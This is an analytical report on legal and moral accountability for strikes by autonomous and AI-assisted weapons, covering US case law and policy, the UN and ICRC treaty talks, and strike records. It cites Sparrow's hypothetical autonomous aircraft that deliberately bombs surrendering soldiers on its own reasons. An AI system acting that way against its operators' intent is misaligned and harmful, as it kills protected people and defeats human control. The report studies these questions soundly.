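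Hathaway and Khan studied more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties and concluded that many errors came from failures in the system. Hathaway, who wrote their article's proposals for reform without Khan, argues that punishing more individuals would not reduce such errors, and would instead emphasise the state's legal obligation to correct systems that keep producing them.

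### The state

A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if none of its soldiers committed a crime. Article 25 of the Rome Statute preserves this separate responsibility. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do in a conflict, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it.

This rule suits AI targeting because the fault may lie in how several decisions combine. Suppose the programming staff chose a low threshold because they expected the weapon to fly over empty desert, but the planners assumed the threshold was strict and sent it over farmland. Perhaps neither group was reckless, but the state still failed to take feasible precautions, because it could have had the two groups talk to each other.

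The claimant must prove a violation. If everyone did all that was feasible to verify the target and the software still picked a lorry, the state broke no rule and owes the driver's family nothing under this law. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) warns that autonomous weapons may sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and proposes that states pay for "war torts", serious violations of the law of war, even where no person is criminally liable. In a later article, Crootof proposes that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks, which would cover the driver's family.

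It is hard to make a state pay compensation. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and governments usually have immunity in each other's courts. UN investigators can make findings, as they did about Minab, but can't order compensation. Families can try suing in the attacking state's own courts, as relatives of people on an Iranian airliner did after the US warship Vincennes shot it down in 1988.

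### Koohi v. United States

All 290 people on board Iran Air Flight 655 died. Relatives sued the United States for operating the ship negligently, and sued General Electric, RCA and other companies for alleged design defects in the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit dismissed both claims without deciding whether the crew had been negligent or whether Aegis was defective.

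The judges ruled that the case wasn't too political for a court to hear, because the families wanted only money. But nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress has consented to many negligence suits, but not to those arising from the combatant activities of the armed forces "during time of war". The judges held that this exception covers undeclared wars and applies whether the military acts "carefully or negligently, properly or improperly".

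The companies had no immunity of their own, but the judges protected them, reasoning that in combat nobody owes reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force. Letting the families sue would have imposed on the companies a duty that Congress had meant to exclude.

The judges gave several reasons for the exception. They believed Congress didn't want service members to worry about lawsuits in battle, saw little sense in compensating a few victims of negligence among so many victims of war, and doubted that Americans would want to punish their own forces. The first reason is persuasive for a captain with minutes to decide, but much weaker for an engineer who designs a display or selects training pictures years earlier, when more caution would be welcome.

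One judge noted that the United States had paid money to the passengers' estates but had made a point of not admitting wrongdoing. In 1996 it also reached a diplomatic settlement in a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice, agreeing to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, again without admitting legal responsibility.

### What US contractors can still argue

In April 2026, the US Supreme Court limited contractors' legal protection in war zones. The case concerned Fluor, which provided services at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. A Taliban operative employed there by a Fluor subcontractor built a suicide bomb, partly with tools he didn't need for his job, and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army blamed Fluor's poor supervision.

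Lower courts had dismissed Hencely's suit because it arose from combat. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices disagreed. They held that the combatant activities exception protects the government's own decisions, and that the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue. The exception could at most block a suit over conduct that a court can reasonably treat as the military's own decision.

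The justices restated a test for military equipment from *Boyle*, a 1988 case about a helicopter's escape hatch. A manufacturer has a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government about the dangers. The defence generally wouldn't apply if the specifications didn't cover the defect.

Suppose recognition software mistakes refrigerated lorries for launchers because its training pictures included no such lorries. If the air force knew about the gap and approved that exact set of pictures, the company could probably use the *Boyle* defence. If the contract required only "95 per cent accuracy" and let the company choose the pictures, the defence would be much weaker. If the error came from a threshold that the air force set, a court would probably treat the choice of threshold as a military decision and dismiss the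 suit.

The ruling may not help the driver's family. The majority didn't mention *Koohi*, so it is unclear how much of that 1992 decision survives. A contractor's negligence had exposed Hencely, an American soldier, to an enemy attack, while *Koohi* concerned people the United States had fired at. A court could accept the new limits on contractors' defences and still hold that a software company owes no duty of care to someone in the target area. The relatives of an American pilot killed by a faulty air-defence system would have a better argument, because such a system is meant partly to protect friendly forces.

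The three dissenting justices feared that suits like Hencely's would expose sensitive documents and force commanders to testify about wartime decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*, the broader protections that other appeals courts had given contractors no longer stand, and Congress could change the rule by statute or leave the courts to develop the law.

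Criminal law provides even less recourse against companies. The ICC can try only natural persons, not manufacturers. An executive who supplied a weapon would be guilty of aiding a crime only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that the draft rules under discussion at the UN also assign no responsibility to the companies that build these systems.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

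The difficulties discussed so far involve proof, jurisdiction and immunity, and better laws could reduce them. But some philosophers argue that with certain machines there may be nobody it would be fair to blame, whatever the law says. Andreas Matthias made this argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), before autonomous weapons became a diplomatic issue.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to influence it.
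2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. If the operator follows the instructions and the machine fails, the manufacturer is responsible. If the operator ignores them, the operator is responsible.
3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict its behaviour.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

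Most of the weapons covered so far have target profiles that stay fixed during a mission, so the third step applies to them only in a weaker form. It still applies because people often can't follow how a learned system reaches its results and, as Greipl explains, have to predict its behaviour from what they have seen it do before.

Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that, for reasons of its own, deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. He argued that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for such deaths, because the people on both sides deserve at least that much respect.

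Sparrow then considers who could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the military that the system could attack the wrong target, and they can't foresee every choice an autonomous machine will make. The commanding officer ordered the mission, but if the machine selects its own targets, the order didn't determine whom it killed. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it. Since nobody can be held responsible, Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use such a weapon.

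### Do the replies close the gap?

A person can be responsible for a risk without knowing who will be harmed. A driver who speeds past a school doesn't know which child might run into the road, but is still to blame if one does and is killed. Similarly, the commander on the farmland knew that about a third of the matches would be wrong, and didn't need to know which lorry the drone would hit to be responsible for the strike.

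Commanders who use artillery accept responsibility for shells that go astray, and Sparrow considers whether they might do the same for autonomous weapons. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails as machines become more autonomous, because their choices no longer follow from the commander's orders. But a drone that matches shapes against a profile does not act on reasons of its own. It makes errors at some rate, as artillery does, so the comparison holds up well for current weapons.

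It works less well if nobody knows the rate. A commander may have only a figure from a test range, which can be far too optimistic for unfamiliar terrain. The commander might still be to blame for launching with so little information. But if superiors had said the figure applied everywhere, most of the blame would belong to them.

If the commander knew the risk, reduced it as far as possible and had a good enough reason to take it, nobody may be to blame for the driver's death. Heller regards this as ordinary bad luck in war, no different from the malfunction of a normally reliable cruise missile. On this view, autonomous weapons would create a new problem only if they caused more deaths for which nobody is to blame than human soldiers do.

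Bo agrees that war already has an accountability gap but denies that it is inevitable. Bo argues that governments too often call a strike a mistake before anyone has checked whether the system made the error likely. Bo also doubts that anyone can cleanly compare human and machine errors, because people label the training data and the software then influences what people decide. Heller is right that some deaths are nobody's fault, but an investigator can't tell which ones without examining the choices made before the strike.

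Philosophers use the term "tracing" for following responsibility back to earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but is responsible for deciding to drink and drive. Similarly, an officer who released software without the required tests may be responsible for a strike years later, even if nobody could have prevented it in the last ten seconds.

Tracing responsibility back to an officer's earlier choice works if that choice was wrong and the officer could have foreseen where it might lead. It often ends with a dozen people who were each slightly careless. Bo quotes Hathaway and Khan on ordinary targeting, where the analyst feels that the commander forced an unrealistic casualty estimate, the commander believes that the information was good, and each can blame someone else for the deaths. Software adds more people to this chain, including some who label pictures for a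 living and may not know that the pictures will be used in a weapon. In such cases it makes more sense to hold the state responsible than to search for one guilty person.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven try to prevent the problem rather than solve it afterwards. They set two conditions for control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to be in a position both to understand what the system can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for it.

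The drone without a data link does badly on the tracking condition. Its users want it to spare a launcher with a family beside it, but its software looks only for launchers, so the family's presence doesn't affect what it does. Adding a person who approved each match without looking for civilians would not help much. But a weapon with no operator could meet the condition where few facts matter and its sensors can detect them. The CAPTOR mine probably came close in deep water.

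The drone would meet the second condition if the commander understood the estimate for the box and accepted responsibility for the launch. No single person would have understood enough if the engineers understood the software but knew nothing about the farmland, and the commander knew the farmland but believed the advertised accuracy.

These conditions make a gap less likely, but they don't identify who is to blame when a force uses a weapon that doesn't meet them. The obvious candidate is whoever approved the weapon, which again raises the question of what that person knew. DiNapoli also wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for AI in targeting, and argues that several measures at different stages of development and use can provide that control. This approach could spread responsibility to people far from the launch, provided the Pentagon gives each of them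 a definite duty.

### Blame for the nearest operator

When an automated system fails, people may be quick to blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

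Elish's evidence includes the history of aviation, where, as Bo recounts, automated systems took over more and more control of flights while responsibility stayed with the pilot. Bo sees the same tendency in some self-driving car cases. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

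An operator who approves the drone's matches is in a similar position. If the operator had ten seconds, a blurred picture and a commander who wanted quick approvals, the mistaken strike on the lorry was largely the result of other people's decisions, even though the operator signed the approval and had the power to reject the target. Bo cites Kwik's term for this, a "forced error". A rule that a human must approve every strike can therefore make accountability worse if the force doesn't also give that person enough time and information to refuse.

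Operators sometimes deserve the blame, as when they see a school bus and approve the strike anyway, or stop looking at the pictures out of boredom. A fair investigation would establish whether another trained operator, with the same display and the same amount of time, would probably have caught the error.

### Five faults

The table lists five faults that could cause a weapon to strike the wrong target. The forums it lists could in principle hear a case. For example, the ICC has jurisdiction over crimes by Russian forces in Ukraine because Ukraine has accepted its authority, but it does not automatically have jurisdiction over American strikes in Iran.

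| Fault | Who made the decision | What a claimant or prosecutor must prove | Possible forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly drawn area | Planners drew it and the commander approved it | For a crime at the ICC, at least virtual certainty that the weapon would hit civilians; elsewhere, perhaps recklessness. For state responsibility, a failure to take feasible precautions | ICC or national criminal court; claim between states |
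| Wrong target class | Political leaders or the force commander approved it | That they knew the class consisted of civilian objects. Not knowing that attacking such objects is a crime is usually no excuse | ICC or national criminal court; claim between states |
| Lax threshold | Programming staff or the commander set it | For discipline, that they broke an order or neglected a duty. For a crime, that they also knew what the setting would do in that area | Military discipline or court martial; claim between states |
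| Defective software | The manufacturer built it and the armed force accepted it | In a US civil suit, that the company owed the victim a duty of care, that the defect caused the harm, and that the defect was not something the government had specified | US civil court, with *Koohi* as an obstacle; contract claim by the government |
| Ignored warning | The operator or commander who received it | That the person understood the warning in time, had the power and duty to stop the attack, and chose not to | Court martial or national criminal court; less certain at the ICC |

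An ignored warning is usually the easiest of these faults to prove against an individual, because a recording may show what the person knew and when. It is also the fault most likely to involve a junior operator. To prosecute a programming officer for setting a lax threshold, an investigator would have to show what the officer knew about a road the officer may never have heard of. Even a court that tried to be fair could therefore convict the operator without hearing from the officer who set the threshold.

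## What limits do governments place on areas, times and target types?

A military can discipline an officer for widening a search area or lowering a threshold only if a rule or an order forbade it. The best-known published rules are American, and they let the commander decide the size of the kill box and the length of the time window. Diplomats in Geneva have tried for more than a decade to agree on international rules, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years.

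### Time, area and human judgment in US policy

The current US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets no maximum area or time. The limits only have to be "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't keep to them must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before it continues. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can't field an autonomous weapon with no limit on time or area.

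The drone over the farmland, limited to 100 square kilometres and one hour, could meet this requirement. If it had no data link, it couldn't consult an operator when the hour ended and would have to stop. A box of about 3,100 square kilometres, the size of those used in the 1991 Gulf War, could also meet the requirement if the commander intended it and the drone reliably stayed inside. The rule protects people from a weapon that strays or searches for too long, but it does much less to protect people in a box that is too busy for the software to handle. The directive's "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" could include the amount of civilian traffic, but the directive doesn't set a figure.

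Designers must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Scharre, US diplomats have built their position at the UN on this phrase. The Pentagon has kept it since 2012. The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. A commander using a weapon that selects its own targets can exercise that judgment when choosing the weapon, the area and the target class. Campaigners want a stronger standard, usually "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the risks.

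The directive is just as flexible about errors. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states that this doesn't mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. It makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but contains no threshold itself. An officer who launched the drone knowing that a third of its matches would be wrong would break no numerical limit in the directive, but would still have to obey the law of war.

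### Which weapons need senior approval

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

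At the first review, the officials must verify that the design accounts for risks to non-targets. By the second, monitoring must be in place for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could cause failures. Tests must also have shown that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

A semi-autonomous weapon needs no such review if it has no autonomous mode, so the need for review depends largely on whether an operator has selected the targets. Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft finds six launchers driving in convoy, and an operator sends six munitions after them. That convoy is a specific target group, so the munitions can count as semi-autonomous even if software decides which one hits which launcher. If the operator sent the same munitions to search the square for any launcher of that model, they would be autonomous.

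No one assigns a particular vehicle to each munition in either case. But the operator who chose the convoy knew it existed and could check what was in it before the launch. This is a good reason to treat the two missions differently, although the check does little to protect a civilian lorry that joins the convoy afterwards.

US commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon so that it works outside the categories exempt from review, even if they only change a setting. With a bomb like the SPICE-250, for example, they could not switch on automatic selection of a second vehicle without that approval.

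Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review. The main group is operator-supervised systems that protect crewed ships, vehicles or bases from sudden or massed attacks. Systems that protect uncrewed vehicles are exempt too, and Scharre points out that the directive doesn't limit this exemption to sudden or massed attacks. Both exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons that target people, but they would have to go through the senior review.

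The exemption for defensive systems makes sense when a crew has only seconds to stop a missile. It also covers the kind of automatic air defence that killed the F/A-18 pilot in 2003, so exempt weapons are not necessarily low-risk. They must still pass testing and a legal review.

An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, target sets or operating environment take it outside the original approval. The new review could catch some of the failures that researchers found when they tested recognition software in unfamiliar scenes. A drone approved for open desert, for example, might need another review before a force used it over farmland with a public road. The directive doesn't specify how large a change has to be to require a review, and the service that owns the weapon has to submit it.

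The deputy defence secretary can waive the whole senior review in cases of urgent military need, and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver. Under wartime pressure, the deputy secretary could therefore waive the review just when a force is about to send a weapon somewhere new.

### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 text in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue it and called for yearly reviews afterwards. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which makes the deadline 3 September. The Pentagon had not released the update by late September, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, in which the Indian news agency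 IANS summarises Washington Post reporting. No later release has come to light, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

The memorandum gives little indication of what will change. It mentions neither the senior review nor the phrase about human judgment. It directs national security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to ensure that their AI is reliable and controllable. Officials could cite these instructions to justify either shortening the senior review or keeping it.

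The memorandum is clearer about limits that companies might impose. It requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. Anthropic, which supplies AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, had already fallen out with the Pentagon over such limits. NDTV reports that the company considered the technology too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and wanted people to make the final decision to use force. The memorandum leaves such limits to the government, so the content of the missing directive matters more.

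### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the procedures US forces use to decide what to attack, and approved the new edition in April without announcing it. The new edition is unclassified but not public, and the only edition the public can obtain dates from 2018. Bloomberg reporters read the new edition, and NDTV carried their account.

A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates actions, and predicts a shift to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". But other passages warn against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the document doesn't supply. Commanders remain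 responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That can be true today even if the doctrine's prediction is correct. Monitoring is harder than approval in one important respect, because a strike that needs no approval goes ahead even if the operator is distracted. The doctrine doesn't authorise any particular weapon, and under the 2023 directive an offensive weapon of this kind would need senior approval. If the rewritten directive weakened that review, little else in published US policy would prevent the use of such weapons.

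### Britain and Russia

Britain's plans to let machines help choose targets have drawn criticism at home. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), published by the charity Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about human control, civilian casualties and the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. Without those records, the government is limited in what it can claim about human control and can't show that software would harm fewer civilians.

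The British government supports international talks but has not committed itself to a treaty. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate praised the UN experts' work and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support", according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a Guardian report, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that develop AI weapons and prefer a non-binding agreement.

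Russia was much blunter at the preparatory meeting. Its delegate accepted that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and called human control an important way to comply with it. But he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans, and wanted each state to decide what form human control should take.

That last condition takes away most of the value of the first two. If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia attack is right, Russian operators chose the petrol station and let the software choose which object to hit there. A government free to define human control could decide that choosing the station was enough to meet the requirement. The United States also leaves much to its own judgment, but its directive at least commits it to a process that outsiders can read and criticise.

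### What the UN experts agreed

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and ban blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) met for 30 days in all to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

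An earlier draft contained limits much like those a planner sets for a searching weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), as it stood on 18 December, would have had states restrict:

- the types of targets
- the duration of the operation
- its geographical scope
- the number of engagements a weapon could carry out by itself

It also called for a defined perimeter, and for designs that prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. People would have to be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it would have to be able to destroy or disable itself. The draft gave no figures for any of these limits and used "should" rather than "must", so each state would have set its own. The US directive has no equivalent to the limit on engagements. Such a limit would be useful on the farmland, because a commander who allowed the drones only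 two strikes would ensure that no more than two were wrong, however many lorries drove through.

Negotiators weakened the text on the last day. According to IANS, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it after UN staff had switched off the cameras and civil society observers had been asked to leave. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and it covers only humanitarian law instead of all international law. IANS also reports that the two delegations removed a requirement for people to review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

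It is harder to tell what happened to the limits on targets, time, area and engagements. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told the preparatory meeting that the adopted elements specify how people are to exercise control and judgment, but he didn't list the measures. Human Rights Watch doesn't include the four limits among the cuts, but this is only weak evidence that they survived, because the organization doesn't mention the removal of human review either.

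The report still affirms that human control and judgment are necessary to comply with the law. In a debate transcribed by the United Nations, Greece preferred the wording "human judgment and control" but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that people would exercise the control.

The description of the weapons is also unsettled. It covers weapons and components "operating together" that are capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, when no human operator intervenes. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari objects that "capable" may be too broad. A surveillance sensor that could feed data to such a weapon might count as part of it, and might then need its own legal review. The description could then also cover some of the decision-support software that the Pentagon's directive leaves out,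 though Sari doubts that the drafters decided whether they intended this.

Delegates also disagreed about weapons whose target a person has already chosen. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation wanted to exclude them regardless of the timing because it thought the deciding factor was who determined the target. The United States treats semi-autonomous weapons separately for a similar reason.

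### The limits the ICRC wants

The ICRC's position paper (2026) proposes a new treaty with stricter limits. The treaty would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It would limit the targets, duration, area and scale of all other autonomous weapons, and forces could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects were present. People would have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

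| Question | US directive (2023) | UN draft (December 2025) | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large an area, and for how long? | Whatever fits the commander's intentions | A defined perimeter and a limited duration, with no figures | Limited area and duration, with no civilians or civilian objects present |
| How many strikes? | No specific limit | A limit on autonomous engagements, with no figure | A limit on scale |
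| Which objects? | No list; a major change to the target set needs a new review | "Military objects" | Only objects that are military by nature |
| May it target people? | Yes, after senior review | No specific ban | No |
| How does an attack end? | The weapon stops or asks an operator if it can't keep to its limits | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or self-deactivation | A human supervisor can intervene and deactivate it |

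The restriction to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, excludes objects whose status depends on how people use them. It would rule out the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and any pickup truck. It would not protect the timber lorry on the farmland, because the commander there had chosen a proper military class and the software misidentified the lorry.

The lorry driver's safety would depend on the requirement that no civilians be present. Read literally, that requirement excludes any square with a barn in it, which is most inhabited land, and would confine autonomous weapons mainly to the sea, the air and empty desert. Armed forces that expect to hunt rocket launchers among farms are unlikely to accept the requirement, but the invented figures for the farmland illustrate why the ICRC asks for it.

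The experts' text fell short of these proposals even before the final cuts. The ICRC complained in August 2026 that the July draft had dropped the restriction to objects that are military by nature and contained no ban on weapons that target people. It suggested wording to restore the restriction and add a ban. The ban would cover any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. A weapon that recognises tanks would remain lawful under this wording, even though tanks have crews.

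The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Wounded or surrendering soldiers are at risk as well as civilians. Police forces might also adopt such weapons, although human rights law lets police use force only as a last resort. Armed groups or criminals could acquire the weapons too.

A ban of this kind would be simpler to apply than a general duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. If the drones near Bakhmut carried a profile for "person", the ban would have made their use illegal whether or not they hit a civilian. But it would put armies at the greatest disadvantage where they have the strongest reasons to want these weapons, on a front line full of infantry where jamming cuts the link to the operator.

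### The November 2026 conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Any one of them could have blocked it, because the convention works by consensus.

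Antena 3 describes Russia as the leader of the opposition and reports that diplomats accused it of deliberately obstructing the talks. They said the Americans had looked for a compromise. The talks ran overnight until shortly before five on Saturday morning.

The parties agreed on a two-year mandate to develop an instrument by consensus. Anews reports that the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

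Support for binding rules is broad, though the published counts measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including a majority of the convention's parties (70). By November, around 100 states wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press. The ICRC cites an October resolution of a UN General Assembly committee in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument, though some of them may have had a non-binding one in mind.

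The positions of several large states are also less clear than these totals suggest. Antena 3 reports that European and NATO states, China and Iran said they supported or were open to a new protocol, but the same article lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law. Those three may have been willing to discuss a protocol while hoping for something weaker than a binding law.

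### The case for and against binding rules

Opponents argue that existing law is enough. Russia's delegate argued this in September and said autonomous weapons could reduce war's harm to civilians. According to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines. The United States also sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

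Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but how it applies to a searching weapon is uncertain. Sari and the ICRC disagree about whether the same treaty article allows software to verify a target after launch, so two states could follow the existing law in good faith and set very different limits.

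Russia's claim that these weapons may spare civilians is plausible in some settings, but each setting needs its own evidence. A weapon that recognises radar signals may well hit fewer civilian objects than unguided shells. To show that a drone over farmland spares civilians, a government would need to compare mistaken-attack rates, as CNA recommended.

Supporters of a treaty worry partly that national rules will be inconsistent. Austria warned the September meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law, and argued that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. Brazil's ambassador complained in November that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Another weakness of national rules is that a government can waive or change them without other states having a say. A deputy secretary can waive the main safeguard in the American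 directive, and a president was able to order a rewrite in 90 days.

A treaty would be harder to change, but it would bind only the states that joined. Compliance would also be difficult to check, because inspectors can't see a bomb's software settings from the outside and the drafts give no figures for the most important quantities, such as the size of the area. A binding duty to set "limits" would add little if each commander could decide what they were.

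The ICRC's two clearest proposals, the ban on targeting people and the restriction to objects that are military by nature, don't have this weakness, because an investigator could check a weapon's list of target classes against them. The July draft lacked both. Governments that want them could negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. They could probably agree on stricter limits without Russia's consent, but Russia would not be bound by them. The expert group in Geneva has until 2028 to produce something that Russia, the United States and Austria will all accept.

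## What records would let an investigator trace a strike to a decision?

Limits on area, time and targets help an investigator only if someone recorded them. In at least one case, the US military couldn't determine afterwards whether software had helped find the target.

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces began strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in al-Qaim, in western Iraq, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. Later that month, Schuyler Moore of Central Command told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify targets for the operation. The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error, and Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) prints the replies. A spokesperson first cited an internal investigation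 and reported "no indication that AI was used at any point", but then admitted having "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

The second reply undermines the first, because an investigator who can't tell whether a strike belonged to the AI-assisted group can't rule out AI. Later accounts have overstated the admission. Hehir, for example, applies it to strikes in Iraq in 2024 generally, but the spokesperson was referring to a single strike.

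The gap probably arose because nobody had asked about software. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm, and none examined the technology behind the choice of target. Some lack even more basic facts. According to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, an official report admitting two civilian deaths from that day's strikes didn't specify whether they occurred in Iraq or Syria.

Whether software or a person identified the car matters for al-Rawi's family because it changes what an investigator should check. If the software picked out the car, the investigator should check whether it was the right one, since Airwars reports that the accuracy of Maven's recognition software can fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain like western Iraq. If a person correctly identified the car from other evidence, the investigator should check whether anyone looked for people beside it.

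In another case, Maven's role in an attack became public only in 2026, seven years afterwards, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that the military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role doesn't show that the software made a mistake, since detecting a vehicle is different from judging it hostile. But before the book appeared, outside investigators had no reason to ask how the commander came to notice the vehicle.

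In 2025, the head of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, acknowledged that the agency had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. The disclosure is little help to an investigator if staff don't copy it into the file on the strike.

Better records might also settle the argument over who or what was to blame for the strike on the school in Minab. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an AI model inside Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts can be true, but a log of who or what first nominated the school would show whether it was among those 1,000 targets.

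### Carey's map of permissions

Carey, in his Lieber Institute article, wants commanders to create records as they control their drones. Before launch, a commander would set the target classes, the engagement rules and the degree of autonomy, which together make up a program. The commander would also draw up a map that determines which program applies where.

Carey thinks the program alone is enough for a warship, whose captain can change it as threats change. A drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon and empty ground in one flight, and jamming may prevent anyone from changing its program on the way. The map would therefore work as follows:

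1. Certifiers rate how reliably each system can carry out each program.
2. Commanders divide the operating area into cells and classify each cell by risk.
3. They give each cell a ceiling on autonomy for a limited time.
4. The drone changes program by itself when it crosses a boundary or when a time on its clock passes. After a window expires, it stays in its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation.

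Suppose planners divide the 100 square kilometres of farmland into 100 equal cells. Between 14:00 and 15:00, a drone rated for attacking rocket launchers could act by itself in the empty fields. In cells with the road or a farmhouse, only a drone with a higher rating could do so, and others would need an operator's approval. A drone with a basic rating could strike the timber lorry on the road only if an operator approved the strike or the drone mistook its own position.

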